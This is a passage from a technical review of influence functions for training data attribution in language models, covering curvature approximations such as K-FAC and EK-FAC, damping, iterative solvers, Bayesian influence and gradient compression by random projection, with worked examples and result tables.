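A high average is also a poor guide to a bin's total contribution to training. The study samples bins equally where it can, even though the largest bin in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest.

To check the scores, they used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose what it learned from chosen texts. Within each of 24 topics, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones, using three seeds. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost, at the median, when they unlearned the influential documents instead of random ones.

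| Benchmark | Extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly passed the test for social reasoning, but barely passed or failed it for knowledge. For science reasoning, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The test also doesn't match the main claim very well, because it compares documents within a topic and never compares formats. It mostly checks the document-level ranking that Matlin and colleagues consider too noisy.

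Unlearning is a weaker test than retraining without the data, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents it as a causal test of what would happen if the data were deleted. Unlearning pushes the parameters along the gradients of the chosen documents. The influential documents are those whose gradients align with the benchmark's, so unlearning them should do some extra damage even if a model trained without them would have done just as well. The negative result for ARC-Challenge shows that this damage doesn't always occur.

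Matlin and colleagues repeated the study on two other open models with different training corpora. Unlearning again damaged social reasoning selectively, but the influential regions of the corpus differed, so a map made for one model may not hold for another.

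## Approximating and inverting the curvature matrix

The full curvature matrix of a large language model is too large to store, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Researchers could not use the full matrix even with unlimited samples. They therefore approximate it with a matrix that has fewer unknowns and apply the inverse of that matrix, usually with damping, to the query gradient. Both the approximation and the inversion can add bias that more data will not remove.

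### The ladder of approximations

The usual approximations to the curvature matrix save storage by discarding some of the curvature, and those that save more storage discard more of it. The table shows the storage each one needs for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights.

| Matrix | What it discards, compared with the one above | Numbers to store for the layer |
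|---|---|---|
| Hessian | nothing | 2.8 × 10¹⁴, plus interactions with all other layers |
| GGN | the curvature of the network itself | the same |
| Block-diagonal GGN | interactions between layers | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| EK-FAC | most interactions within the layer | 50 million |
| K-FAC | the link between the layer's inputs and its gradients | 34 million |
| Diagonal | all interactions between weights | 17 million |
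| Identity | all curvature | none |

The order is loose near the bottom. A diagonal matrix has the correct curvature for each weight taken alone, which K-FAC generally doesn't.

The first step, replacing the Hessian with the GGN, introduces no error if the target is the proximal Bregman response, but the discarded remainder R can matter if the target is retraining. Hong and colleagues note that in networks with piecewise-linear activations, R has no entries within a layer, so ignoring interactions between layers removes it entirely. Transformers don't meet this condition, because attention is not piecewise linear. In the small networks Hong and colleagues measured, R shrank during training and grew with depth.

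The next step makes the matrix block-diagonal by ignoring interactions between layers, so it misses how a change in one layer can compensate for a change in another. Suppose two weights in different layers affect the output in nearly the same way, so each has curvature 1 and their interaction is 0.9. If the query gradient and the training gradient are both (1, 1), the exact score is 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05, but the block-diagonal matrix gives 2. If both gradients are (1, −1), the exact score is 2/0.1 = 20, but the block-diagonal matrix again gives 2. Because the approximation can overestimate some scores and underestimate others, it can change rankings.

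Some theory supports this step. For networks with one hidden layer and random weights, the interactions between blocks become negligible as the number of output classes grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. But language models are also deep, and Hong and colleagues found that interactions between layers made up a much larger share of the GGN in deeper networks.

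Dropping these interactions also helps because the score becomes a sum with one term per layer. Grosse and colleagues used these terms to conclude that the most abstract patterns of influence are concentrated in the middle layers. The split between layers is harder to interpret when layers have overlapping functions, as the two weights above show.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Even a single layer's block of the GGN is too large to store. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) shrinks it by using the structure of the gradient. Let a be the layer's input and W its weights, so that its output is Wa. Let g be the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to W is then g aᵀ. Written as one long vector, it is a ⊗ g, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of a by every entry of g. The exact block is

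E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ],

and K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

A ⊗ B, with A = E[aaᵀ] and B = E[ggᵀ].

The inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹. Applying it to a gradient V, arranged in the same shape as the weights, only requires computing B⁻¹ V A⁻¹. For the layer in the table, this means inverting two matrices of width 4,096 instead of one of width 16.8 million.

The replacement is exact if the inputs are independent of the gradients, but it can be far off if they are not. For example, a single weight's input might be 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the rest, while the squared gradient g² averages 0.02 when the input is 1 and 0.18 when it is 0. The weight affects the output only when its input is 1, so the true curvature is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 0.5, by the average squared gradient, 0.1, and gets 0.05. If the two averages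 of g² were swapped, the true curvature would be 0.09 and K-FAC would still give 0.05.

EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors (the matrix's principal directions) but measures the eigenvalues (the curvature along them) afresh. Let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be the eigenvectors of A and B, and let Q = Q_A ⊗ Q_B. EK-FAC uses

Q Λ Qᵀ, with Λᵢᵢ = E[(Qᵀ(a ⊗ g))ᵢ²],

where Λ is diagonal. Each eigenvalue is now the average squared gradient along its own direction, whereas K-FAC multiplies an eigenvalue of A by one of B. In the single-weight example, EK-FAC gives the correct 0.01. Damping is also easy, because it just adds λ to every Λᵢᵢ.

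EK-FAC's directions can still be wrong. If the block's true principal directions don't have the product form of Q, the gradient's components along EK-FAC's directions will be correlated, and a diagonal Λ cannot represent those correlations.

EK-FAC also takes a lot of memory. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues need 5.25 times as much storage as the weights. For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each of the two factors into two blocks and ignoring interactions between the blocks. They also computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This leaves attention weights out of the score, which goes further than simplifying the curvature.

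### Weights shared across tokens

The K-FAC formula assumes that a layer uses its weights once per example, but a transformer applies the same weights at every token. The gradient for a text with T tokens is therefore a sum,

Σₜ aₜ ⊗ gₜ,

and its average outer product includes cross terms between positions. Cross terms between different predictions average to zero when the tokens come from the model. These cross terms are different, because they link positions where the layer used its weights. The prediction at position 50 sends gradients back through the layer at many earlier positions, so the contributions from positions 3 and 20 can be correlated even when every token is sampled correctly.

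The size of the effect depends on the direction. The curvature of the sum is T times that of one position if the contributions are independent with mean zero, and T² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens, for which the two cases differ by a factor of 512. They suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be close to the independent case, while directions related to a text's overall topic may be correlated over long distances. If so, no single scaling factor would fit both kinds of direction.

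They computed A and B as if the tokens were independent, then measured each eigenvalue using the gradient summed over the whole text. This makes the curvature along each of EK-FAC's directions right on average, although the directions themselves still depend on the independence assumption. EK-FAC also still misses correlations between tokens that don't line up with those directions. K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction has no comparable way to fix the scale, so EK-FAC's advantage over it may be larger in transformers than in networks that use each weight once.

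### The lower rungs, TrackStar and DataInf

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used a diagonal matrix for small models built like GPT-2. They computed it from the tokens in the data, so it is the diagonal of an empirical Fisher. Because the influence formula is symmetric, moving the parameters slightly along the inverse curvature times the query gradient changes the loss on each training text in proportion to that text's influence score. They took ten such steps in each direction on a generated text and compared the two models' losses on the training texts, which avoids computing any training gradients. But they ranked texts by the absolute difference in loss, so the ranking doesn't separate texts that helped from texts that hurt.

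TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed to trace facts to pretraining data, combines several approximations. It rescales gradients using the optimiser's record of squared gradients, which is similar to a diagonal empirical Fisher. It also shortens the gradients by random projection and applies a task-specific curvature correction to the shortened gradients. For this reason, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) places it between EK-FAC and the identity. Its cruder curvature approximation lets TrackStar cover a whole pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens, although the stored gradients can take up to 87 terabytes.

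DataInf simplifies the inversion instead of the matrix, so it is harder to rank against the other approximations. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, describe it as replacing the inverse with a closed-form expression that is fast even for large models, but they warn that its theoretical error may be significant. That error adds to any error in the curvature matrix itself.

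### Which step costs the most

Hong and colleagues measured the cost of each step from the Hessian to K-FAC, using networks small enough for every matrix to be computed exactly. They trained fully connected networks of various depths and widths on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training data and retrained 50 times on each half, or about 5,000 retrainings. This gave them the linear datamodelling score (LDS) for each matrix. To measure the error of a substitute matrix Ĥ, they applied its inverse to a training gradient v, multiplied the result by the true Hessian H, and compared the outcome with v:

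‖H Ĥ⁻¹ v − v‖² / ‖v‖².

More accurate matrices generally gave attributions with a higher LDS. A better matrix might have made no difference, because influence functions also rest on other assumptions that these networks violate.

The next table shows how much each of the four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total deterioration, for an eight-layer network after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes over the data.

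| Step | Share of matrix error, % (10 / 100 / 1,000 passes) | Share of fall in LDS, % (10 / 100 / 1,000 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 4 / 3 / 0 | 72 / 19 / 5 |
| GGN to block-diagonal | 7 / 13 / 8 | 13 / 26 / 47 |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30 / 27 / 51 | −2 / 30 / 9 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60 / 58 / 41 | 18 / 24 / 39 |

The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 41% to 60% of the matrix error. It contributes the most error after 10 and 100 passes, but after 1,000 passes the step from the block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC contributes more.

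Each column of Hong and colleagues' LDS figures sums to 100, so the numbers are shares of the total change, not points of LDS, although they refer to the 72 as percentage points. After 1,000 passes the methods perform almost equally well, so the 47% in that column is a share of a small loss.

The paper's abstract attributes most of both the matrix error and the lost influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. This mostly holds for the matrix error, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for less than half of the fall in LDS in every setting. Part of the reason may be that the error measure penalizes underestimates of curvature much more than overestimates. If Ĥ makes a direction's curvature ten times too small, that direction contributes an error of (10 − 1)² = 81, compared with (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if Ĥ makes it ten times too large.

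The most worrying result for language models is probably the 72% for dropping R after 10 passes, because language models are also unconverged and imperfect predictors, like the network early in training. If dropping R matters as much for them, a better approximation of the GGN wouldn't fix the main problem. But the evidence is thin, because the study included no transformers and no weights shared across positions. Hong and colleagues also ignored every direction with curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value instead of using damping, so the results don't show how the steps compare in the damped versions that people use on language models.

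### How damping changes a score

Errors in small eigenvalues matter so much because the influence formula divides by them. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the query gradient is (1, 0.1) and the training gradient is (1, −0.2). The exact score is

(1 × 1)/1 + (0.1 × −0.2)/0.01 = 1 − 2 = −1.

If the query is a loss, this training text hurts. With damping of 0.1, the score becomes

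1/1.1 − 0.02/0.11 = 0.91 − 0.18 = +0.73,

and the same text appears to help. Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity gives 1 − 0.02 = +0.98. The sign changes when the damping reaches about 0.0102, which is barely more than the smaller curvature. Ignoring the flat direction entirely, as a threshold would, gives +1.

Damping introduces this bias but reduces variance. Suppose sampling noise makes the estimate of the smaller curvature either 0.005 or 0.015, with equal probability. The table shows the resulting scores, whose true value is −1.

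| Damping | Score if the estimate is 0.005 | Score if it is 0.015 | Average | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | −0.33 | −1.67 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| 0.005 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | −0.34 | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 1.73 |

Some damping improves the estimates here, but too much is worse than none. With damping of 0.1, repeated estimates agree almost perfectly but all have the wrong sign, so a researcher who checked only reproducibility would miss the error.

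Damping introduces no bias if the target itself includes it, as the proximal Bregman response does, and it can also represent the limited length of training. But practitioners often choose λ by a rule of thumb that is based on neither the target nor the length of training. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. In the two-direction example, that rule gives λ ≈ 0.05 and a score of +0.62. In a trained network, a few large eigenvalues can raise the average far above most of the other eigenvalues, and the rule then suppresses most directions.

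As λ grows, the damped inverse approaches a multiple of the identity, and the score approaches a plain product of gradients. Yang and colleagues argue that this product is often good enough because it reliably indicates whether a text helps or hurts, even when the size of the effect is wrong. They trained classifiers on two artificial datasets after flipping some of the labels. With logistic regression, the product of gradients was almost perfectly correlated with the influence score. With a small neural network, the product of gradients separated the mislabelled points from normal ones, but the influence score did not.

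The two-direction example is a counterexample to the general claim about signs, since the product is +0.98 where the exact score is −1. A flipped label is an easy case, because its gradient tends to oppose the validation gradient in the steep directions too. The experiment supports using plain gradients to find mislabelled data, but it provides little evidence on whether they get the sign right for an ordinary pretraining document.

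There is also direct evidence that flat directions carry useful information. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed influence scores for two small image classifiers using only directions with curvature above a cutoff, which they lowered in steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was much worse when they kept only the steep directions. The scores therefore need the flat directions, where sampled estimates of the Fisher matrix are least reliable.

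### Iterative solvers

Another way to apply the inverse is to approach it step by step, without assuming that the matrix has any special structure. LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang used, is based on the series

1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …,

which converges when x is between 0 and 2. The matrix version starts from the query gradient v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G + λI)) rⱼ₋₁.

If the step size α is small enough, αrⱼ approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v. Each step multiplies a vector by G, which takes at least as much computation as a gradient but doesn't require forming G explicitly. A small batch of data is enough to estimate the product. LiSSA avoids inversion bias because it multiplies by the noisy estimate of G and never inverts it. With a fresh batch at every step, the average result is the same as with the exact matrix, though individual runs still vary.

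The main difficulty is that flat directions converge slowly. In the two-direction example with α = 0.5 and no explicit damping, the steep direction is accurate to within 1% after seven terms. But after 20 terms, the flat direction has reached only 9.5 of its final value of 100, and the score is +0.81. The score turns negative only after 139 terms and reaches −0.99 after 1,000.

Wang and colleagues show that stopping the solver after J terms is roughly the same as adding damping of 1/(αJ). With 20 terms, the added damping is 0.1. A researcher can therefore set λ to a tiny value, stop the solver early to save computation, and unknowingly get heavily damped scores.

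LiSSA has to start again for every query, often taking thousands of steps. EK-FAC needs one compute-intensive fit per model, after which each query takes only a few matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues introduced EK-FAC for influence functions in 2023. To check that its scores were as good as LiSSA's, they compared both methods and plain gradient products with the proximal Bregman response, which they computed by optimising its objective directly. The tests covered small regression and image models and one language model with 810 million parameters. For each query, they used 500 training examples and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

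EK-FAC and LiSSA had similar correlations in every test, and both beat plain gradient products. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries. For the shutdown dialogue on the 810-million-parameter model, the top text from EK-FAC at least shared words with the query, while the top text from plain gradient products described pockets and photo mats.

This check justified replacing LiSSA with EK-FAC, but it is weaker evidence that EK-FAC is accurate. Stopping LiSSA too early adds hidden damping, so matching its results is not a demanding standard. For the language model, the target was also approximate, because Grosse and colleagues could not be sure of solving the optimisation problem accurately at that size. They did not repeat the check on the 52-billion-parameter model, which used the extra split within each layer.

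Wang and colleagues later combined the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it with steps of the form

x ← x − α (P + λ̃I)⁻¹ [(G + λI)x − v],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix, λ̃ is its own damping and a fresh batch supplies the estimate of G. The steps stop changing x on average only when (G + λI)x = v, whatever P is. Errors in EK-FAC therefore affect how fast ASTRA converges, but not the answer it converges to. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the smaller curvature in the example as 0.02 instead of 0.01. With α = 1 and no damping, the error in that direction halves at every step, while plain iteration with α = 0.5 removes only half a percent of it.

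ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. Wang and colleagues compared it with plain iteration in four settings. The same learning rate worked for ASTRA in all four, while the best rate for plain iteration varied by a factor of 100. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every test, including one on a fine-tuned GPT-2, and often reached about 0.5. On a convolutional image classifier, ASTRA scores averaged over several trained models reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

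The convolutional result is the most relevant to transformers because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, much as a transformer layer does at every token. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions to handle this weight sharing, but ASTRA's final estimate doesn't depend on them. Averaging over models also helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, probably because averaging reduces errors that differ between training runs but not the bias from EK-FAC's structure, which is similar in every run.

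ASTRA still takes a few hundred steps for each query. This adds little to the total compute when the researcher is computing gradients for millions of training texts anyway, but it adds a lot when there are only a few hundred texts to score. Even a perfect solution has the limits of the damped GGN.

### Sampling parameters instead of inverting a matrix

Kreer and colleagues avoid inversion by looking at how losses vary together when the parameters move around at random. In place of one trained model with parameters θˢ, their Bayesian influence function uses a distribution over nearby models, with density proportional to

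exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ Lᵢ(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²).

Here Lᵢ is the loss on training example i, βᵢ is its weight (normally 1), and γ controls how strongly the distribution concentrates around θˢ. The average of the query f over this distribution is a ratio of two integrals. Differentiating it with respect to βᵢ brings down a factor of −Lᵢ in each integral, so

dE[f]/dβᵢ = −E[f Lᵢ] + E[f] E[Lᵢ] = −Cov(f, Lᵢ).

Removing the example lowers βᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in f is the covariance. If the query is a loss that tends to rise and fall with the training loss, the training example helps.

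This agrees with the classical formula when the losses are nearly linear and the distribution is nearly Gaussian. In the two-direction example, the parameters would have variance 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one, and the covariance would be 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1. In general the leading term is the damped influence score, with γ as the damping on the summed loss. The covariance also includes effects of the curvature of f and Lᵢ, which the classical formula omits.

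Kreer and colleagues draw from the distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the parameters back towards θˢ and adds Gaussian noise. At every draw, they record the loss on every training example and query. The method requires no assumptions about the type of layer, whereas EK-FAC works only for linear and convolutional layers. The method also gives the influence of every training token on every query token at once.

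One source of error in sampling is noise in the estimated covariance. The two-direction example would need about 1,100 independent draws to bring the standard error down to 0.1. Weak relationships are much harder to detect. If the losses on two texts have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error after 1,200 independent draws is almost three times the covariance. Consecutive draws from this kind of sampler are correlated, which increases the noise. Normalising by the standard deviations, as Kreer and colleagues do for their visual examples, doesn't help.

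The sampler may also fail to reach the intended distribution, in which case more draws converge to the wrong answer. Kreer and colleagues note that the usual convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks. Some settings also define the distribution itself, including γ and, in practice, an extra factor that multiplies the training loss. Changing either one changes the quantity being estimated, much as changing λ does, and there is no established way to choose them.

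The results reflect these difficulties. On a small image classifier, the Bayesian scores had about the same LDS as EK-FAC but took five times as long to compute. On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, their best LDS from a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient products. The standard deviations ranged from 0.11 to 0.125. These LDS values are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' because the paper's formula correlates predictions across queries within each retrained model instead of across training subsets.

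Speed is a better argument for the method. In a timing test with 400 training texts and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models, mostly because it has no fitting stage. This advantage shrinks with more queries and training texts, because every draw requires running the model on all of them.

The Bayesian scores and EK-FAC sometimes differ even in sign. For an image of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian scores but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, since training on oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. They also suspect that their settings were too coarse to detect the second effect. Similarly, strong damping in the two-direction example hides the disagreement in the flat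 direction and leaves only the agreement in the steep one.

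## Compressing gradients by projection, low rank and sparsity

Influence scores require a gradient for every training text, so researchers who want to study more than one behaviour must either store those gradients or recompute them for each new query. According to Heo and colleagues, one uncompressed gradient takes 162 megabytes for GPT-2 and about 62 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters. For the larger model, the gradients of a million texts would fill 62 petabytes. Recomputing gradients is slow. In *LoRIF*'s GPT-2 experiments, scoring 233,000 texts against 487 queries took 20 hours with EK-FAC, but less than five minutes with methods that loaded compressed gradients from disk.

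Most pipelines therefore compress each gradient before storing it. Random projections preserve inner products on average but add noise, while truncation methods consistently discard the same kind of signal.

### Random projections

Let g be a training gradient and q a query gradient, each with d entries. A dense random projection multiplies both by the same matrix P, which has m rows (far fewer than d) and random entries with mean zero and variance 1/m. The average of PᵀP over random draws is the identity matrix, so

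E[(Pg)ᵀ(Pq)] = gᵀq.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses gradient projection to attribute the outputs of neural networks. It treats the trained network as linear in its parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. It then projects the gradients, applies the influence formula for logistic regression and averages over several trained models.

The projected inner product is unbiased but noisy. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, its standard deviation is about 1/√m, or 0.016 when m is 4,096. Among a million unrelated texts, the highest score from noise alone would be about 0.076, so a text with a true cosine of 0.05 could rank below an unrelated one. Repeating the search would give the same wrong list unless P was redrawn.

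A dense P is also hard to use on a large model. With 4,096 rows and 8 billion columns, it would take up about 66 terabytes in half precision. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that multiplying a gradient by such a matrix can take more computation than calculating the gradient.

LoGra avoids this by projecting each layer's gradient in two parts. At each token, it shortens the layer's input with one random matrix and the gradient at the layer's output with another. It then takes the outer product of the two results and sums over the tokens. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shortening each side to 64 entries leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers to store. The two random matrices have about 260,000 entries each, while a dense projection matrix for the same layer would have 69 billion.

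This factored projection is also unbiased for inner products, but its noise depends on what the texts share. If two single-token gradients have identical inputs and unrelated output gradients, only the 64-entry output projection can separate them. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.127, eight times that of a dense projection with the same number of stored entries.

*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) saves computation with a sparse projection, which multiplies each gradient entry by a random sign and adds it to one of m slots, chosen at random. The projection is also unbiased, and it can skip entries that are zero.

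They also tested a random mask, which keeps only a random subset of the entries. Rescaling by d/m makes the inner-product estimate unbiased over random choices of the subset, but the estimate is inaccurate when a few entries account for most of the inner product. If a single entry accounts for all of it and the mask keeps a tenth of the entries, the estimate is zero nine times in ten and ten times too large otherwise.

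The random mask's performance varied widely between models. On GPT-2, with 4,096 stored numbers per layer, it had an LDS of 0.239, compared with 0.234 for LoGra, and took about a quarter as long to compress the gradients. On a model that generates piano music, the mask reached only 0.147 with 8,192 stored numbers, while the sparse projection reached 0.386. Hu and colleagues say the mask's surprising effectiveness still needs a theoretical explanation, so there is no good way to predict how well it will work on a new model.

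### Keeping the largest entries or components

Keeping the largest entries of each gradient, rather than random ones, makes the error systematic, and large gradient entries don't always make large contributions to an influence score. In the earlier two-direction example, the training gradient was (1, −0.2) and the exact score was −1. Keeping only the gradient's largest entry changes the score to +1, because the dropped entry, though small, lay in the flat direction, where the inverse curvature multiplies it by 100.

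A learned mask has a similar weakness. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues trained one to preserve the ranking given by plain gradient products, so the objective didn't include curvature. On GPT-2, the learned mask did slightly worse than the random mask at two of the three sizes they tested.

Low-rank compression keeps the largest components of a gradient matrix instead of its largest entries. *LoRIF* first applies LoGra's projection, then approximates the resulting matrix by a sum of c outer products. With c = 1, a 32 × 32 matrix shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 64. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses c = 1 to trace declines in safety back to training data. The approximation always drops the weaker components, including any that come from a short passage in a long document about something else.

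Grosse and colleagues compress the query gradients instead. They compute each training gradient once and compare it with dozens of queries, so they must hold all those query gradients in memory. *LoRIF* reports that they stored a rank-32 approximation of each query gradient after multiplying it by the inverse curvature. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000. Because the truncation comes after the multiplication, it accounts for how much the flat directions matter to the score. It still discards the weaker components of the query gradient, which could be the ones that match a particular training text.

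*LoRIF* tested how much these savings reduce the quality of attribution on GPT-2:

| Method | Storage | LDS | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 2.1 GiB | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| LoGra | 144 GiB | 0.214 | 56 seconds |
| LoGra | 36 GiB | 0.137 | 16 seconds |
| LoRIF, c = 32 | 511 GiB | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, c = 1 | 17 GiB | 0.207 | 26 seconds |
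| LoRIF, c = 1 | 4 GiB | 0.139 | 3 seconds |

LoRIF does well because the low-rank step frees storage for a larger random projection, which improved the LDS more than a higher rank did. Compression probably isn't the only reason EK-FAC does better, since LoGra and LoRIF also use an empirical Fisher as their curvature matrix. Projected gradients with no curvature matrix scored only 0.058 with as much storage as the largest LoGra run. Most of the useful signal therefore depends on the inverse of the curvature matrix, so a compression method has to preserve more than the inner products between gradients.

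### Why the usual justification fails

Researchers usually justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A random projection of n vectors to a dimension proportional to log(n)/ε² preserves all pairwise distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε with high probability. The required dimension doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which makes the lemma attractive for large models.

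But projection methods also project the curvature matrix F and then invert the result. With damping λ, they replace gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹q with

(Pg)ᵀ (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pq).

The lemma applies to Pg and Pq, but not to the inverse of the projected matrix between them. Suppose F has curvature 1 in each of a million directions and there is no damping, so the influence of a unit-length gradient on itself is 1. A projection to 10,000 entries preserves inner products to within about 1%, but the average projected score is 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01, a hundred times too small. This happens because the projected matrix combines the curvature of a million directions into 10,000, which overstates the curvature in each, and the inverse then shrinks the score. When the curvatures are unequal, the error also varies between directions and can change the ranking.

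### The effective dimension

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind GraSS, shows when projection preserves influence scores. Without damping, projection preserves every score exactly if P maps no non-zero vector in the range of F to zero. The range is the set of directions in which F has curvature. This condition requires m to be at least the rank of F, which is the number of independent directions in the range. If m is smaller, some gradient in the range projects to zero, so its projected influence on itself is zero although its true influence is positive. No guarantee on the relative error is then possible.

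When a model has more parameters than training examples, the rank of its empirical Fisher is typically close to the number of examples. An exact projection for a million texts would therefore need about a million entries per text.

Damping reduces this requirement. The relevant quantity is then the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σⱼ λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ),

where λⱼ are the eigenvalues of F. A direction with curvature far above λ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. The table works this out for a matrix with four eigenvalues.

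| Eigenvalue | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Effective dimension | 1.51 | 2.49 | 3.40 |

At λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 2.5, compared with a rank of 4. Hu and colleagues prove that if m is at least a constant times

(d_λ + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of every damped score is at most

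ε √(gᵀF⁻¹g) √(qᵀF⁻¹q),

for all gradients g and q in the range of F. This works because λ makes up most of F + λI in the flat directions, so even a large relative error in F there hardly changes the inverse. They also construct matrices for which a Gaussian projection much smaller than d_λ/ε² fails with constant probability, so no better bound can hold for all matrices.

The guarantee is weaker in flat directions because its error bound uses the inverse without damping. With damping λ = 0.01, a unit-length gradient along a direction with curvature 0.001 has a damped influence on itself of about 91. Its undamped influence is 1,000, so a guarantee with ε = 0.1 allows an error of 100, which is larger than the damped influence. Along a direction with curvature 1, the same guarantee allows an error of 0.1 on a damped influence of 0.99.

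Factored projections keep a similar guarantee when F is exactly a Kronecker product, as K-FAC assumes. Each projection must be large enough for its own factor, with a damping level rescaled by the size of the other factor. The stored length is the product of the two projection sizes, so it grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for a dense projection. Hu and colleagues leave EK-FAC as an open problem because its corrected eigenvalues break the product structure. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover LoGra, which builds its curvature matrix from projected gradients without assuming a Kronecker product.

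### Leakage from unfamiliar queries

These guarantees require both gradients to lie in the range of F. Every training gradient does if F is an empirical Fisher built from all the training data, but the gradient of a new query may have a component orthogonal to the range. That component doesn't affect the true score for a training text, because the damped inverse leaves it orthogonal to the range.

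A projection can mix directions in which F has curvature with directions in which it has none, which Hu and colleagues call leakage. Suppose F has curvature 1 in one direction and 0 in another. The training gradient is (1, 0), the query gradient is (0, 1), and the true score is 0. If the projection adds the two entries, both gradients and the curvature become 1. With λ = 0.01, the projected score is then 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. A query could therefore produce a normal-looking ranked list even if no training text is relevant to it.

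Their bound on the damped leakage is

ε ‖g‖ ‖q⊥‖ (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²),

where q⊥ is the part of the query gradient outside the range and ‖F‖ is the largest curvature. It requires m to grow with the full rank of F, so damping does not reduce the required size as it did for the main result. The bound can also be very loose. For unit-length gradients with ‖F‖ = 1 and λ = 0.01, it equals 20,100ε, although no true damped score could exceed 100.

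Leakage probably matters most for rare or novel behaviours, whose gradients are less likely to resemble those of the training texts. Building F from a small sample of the corpus makes leakage worse, because the gradients of training texts left out of the sample can also lie partly outside F's range.

### Tuning projection size and damping together

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on a logistic regression and a small neural network for handwritten digits, and on a ResNet-9 image classifier. Each model had 5,000 training examples, so the rank of the empirical Fisher was at most 5,000. Its eigenvalues fell quickly, so the effective dimension was much smaller than the rank at moderate damping. The 95th percentile of the normalised error began to fall once m was about as large as the effective dimension, and the added leakage also shrank quickly. The bounds are therefore pessimistic compared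 with these results, though none of the experiments used a language model.

The projected scores were closest to the unprojected ones when damping was strong, but the LDS was usually highest at intermediate damping. Strong damping makes a score easier to compress by suppressing the flat directions, which carried useful signal in the ASTRA experiments. A projection can therefore reproduce a damped score almost perfectly, including its bias.

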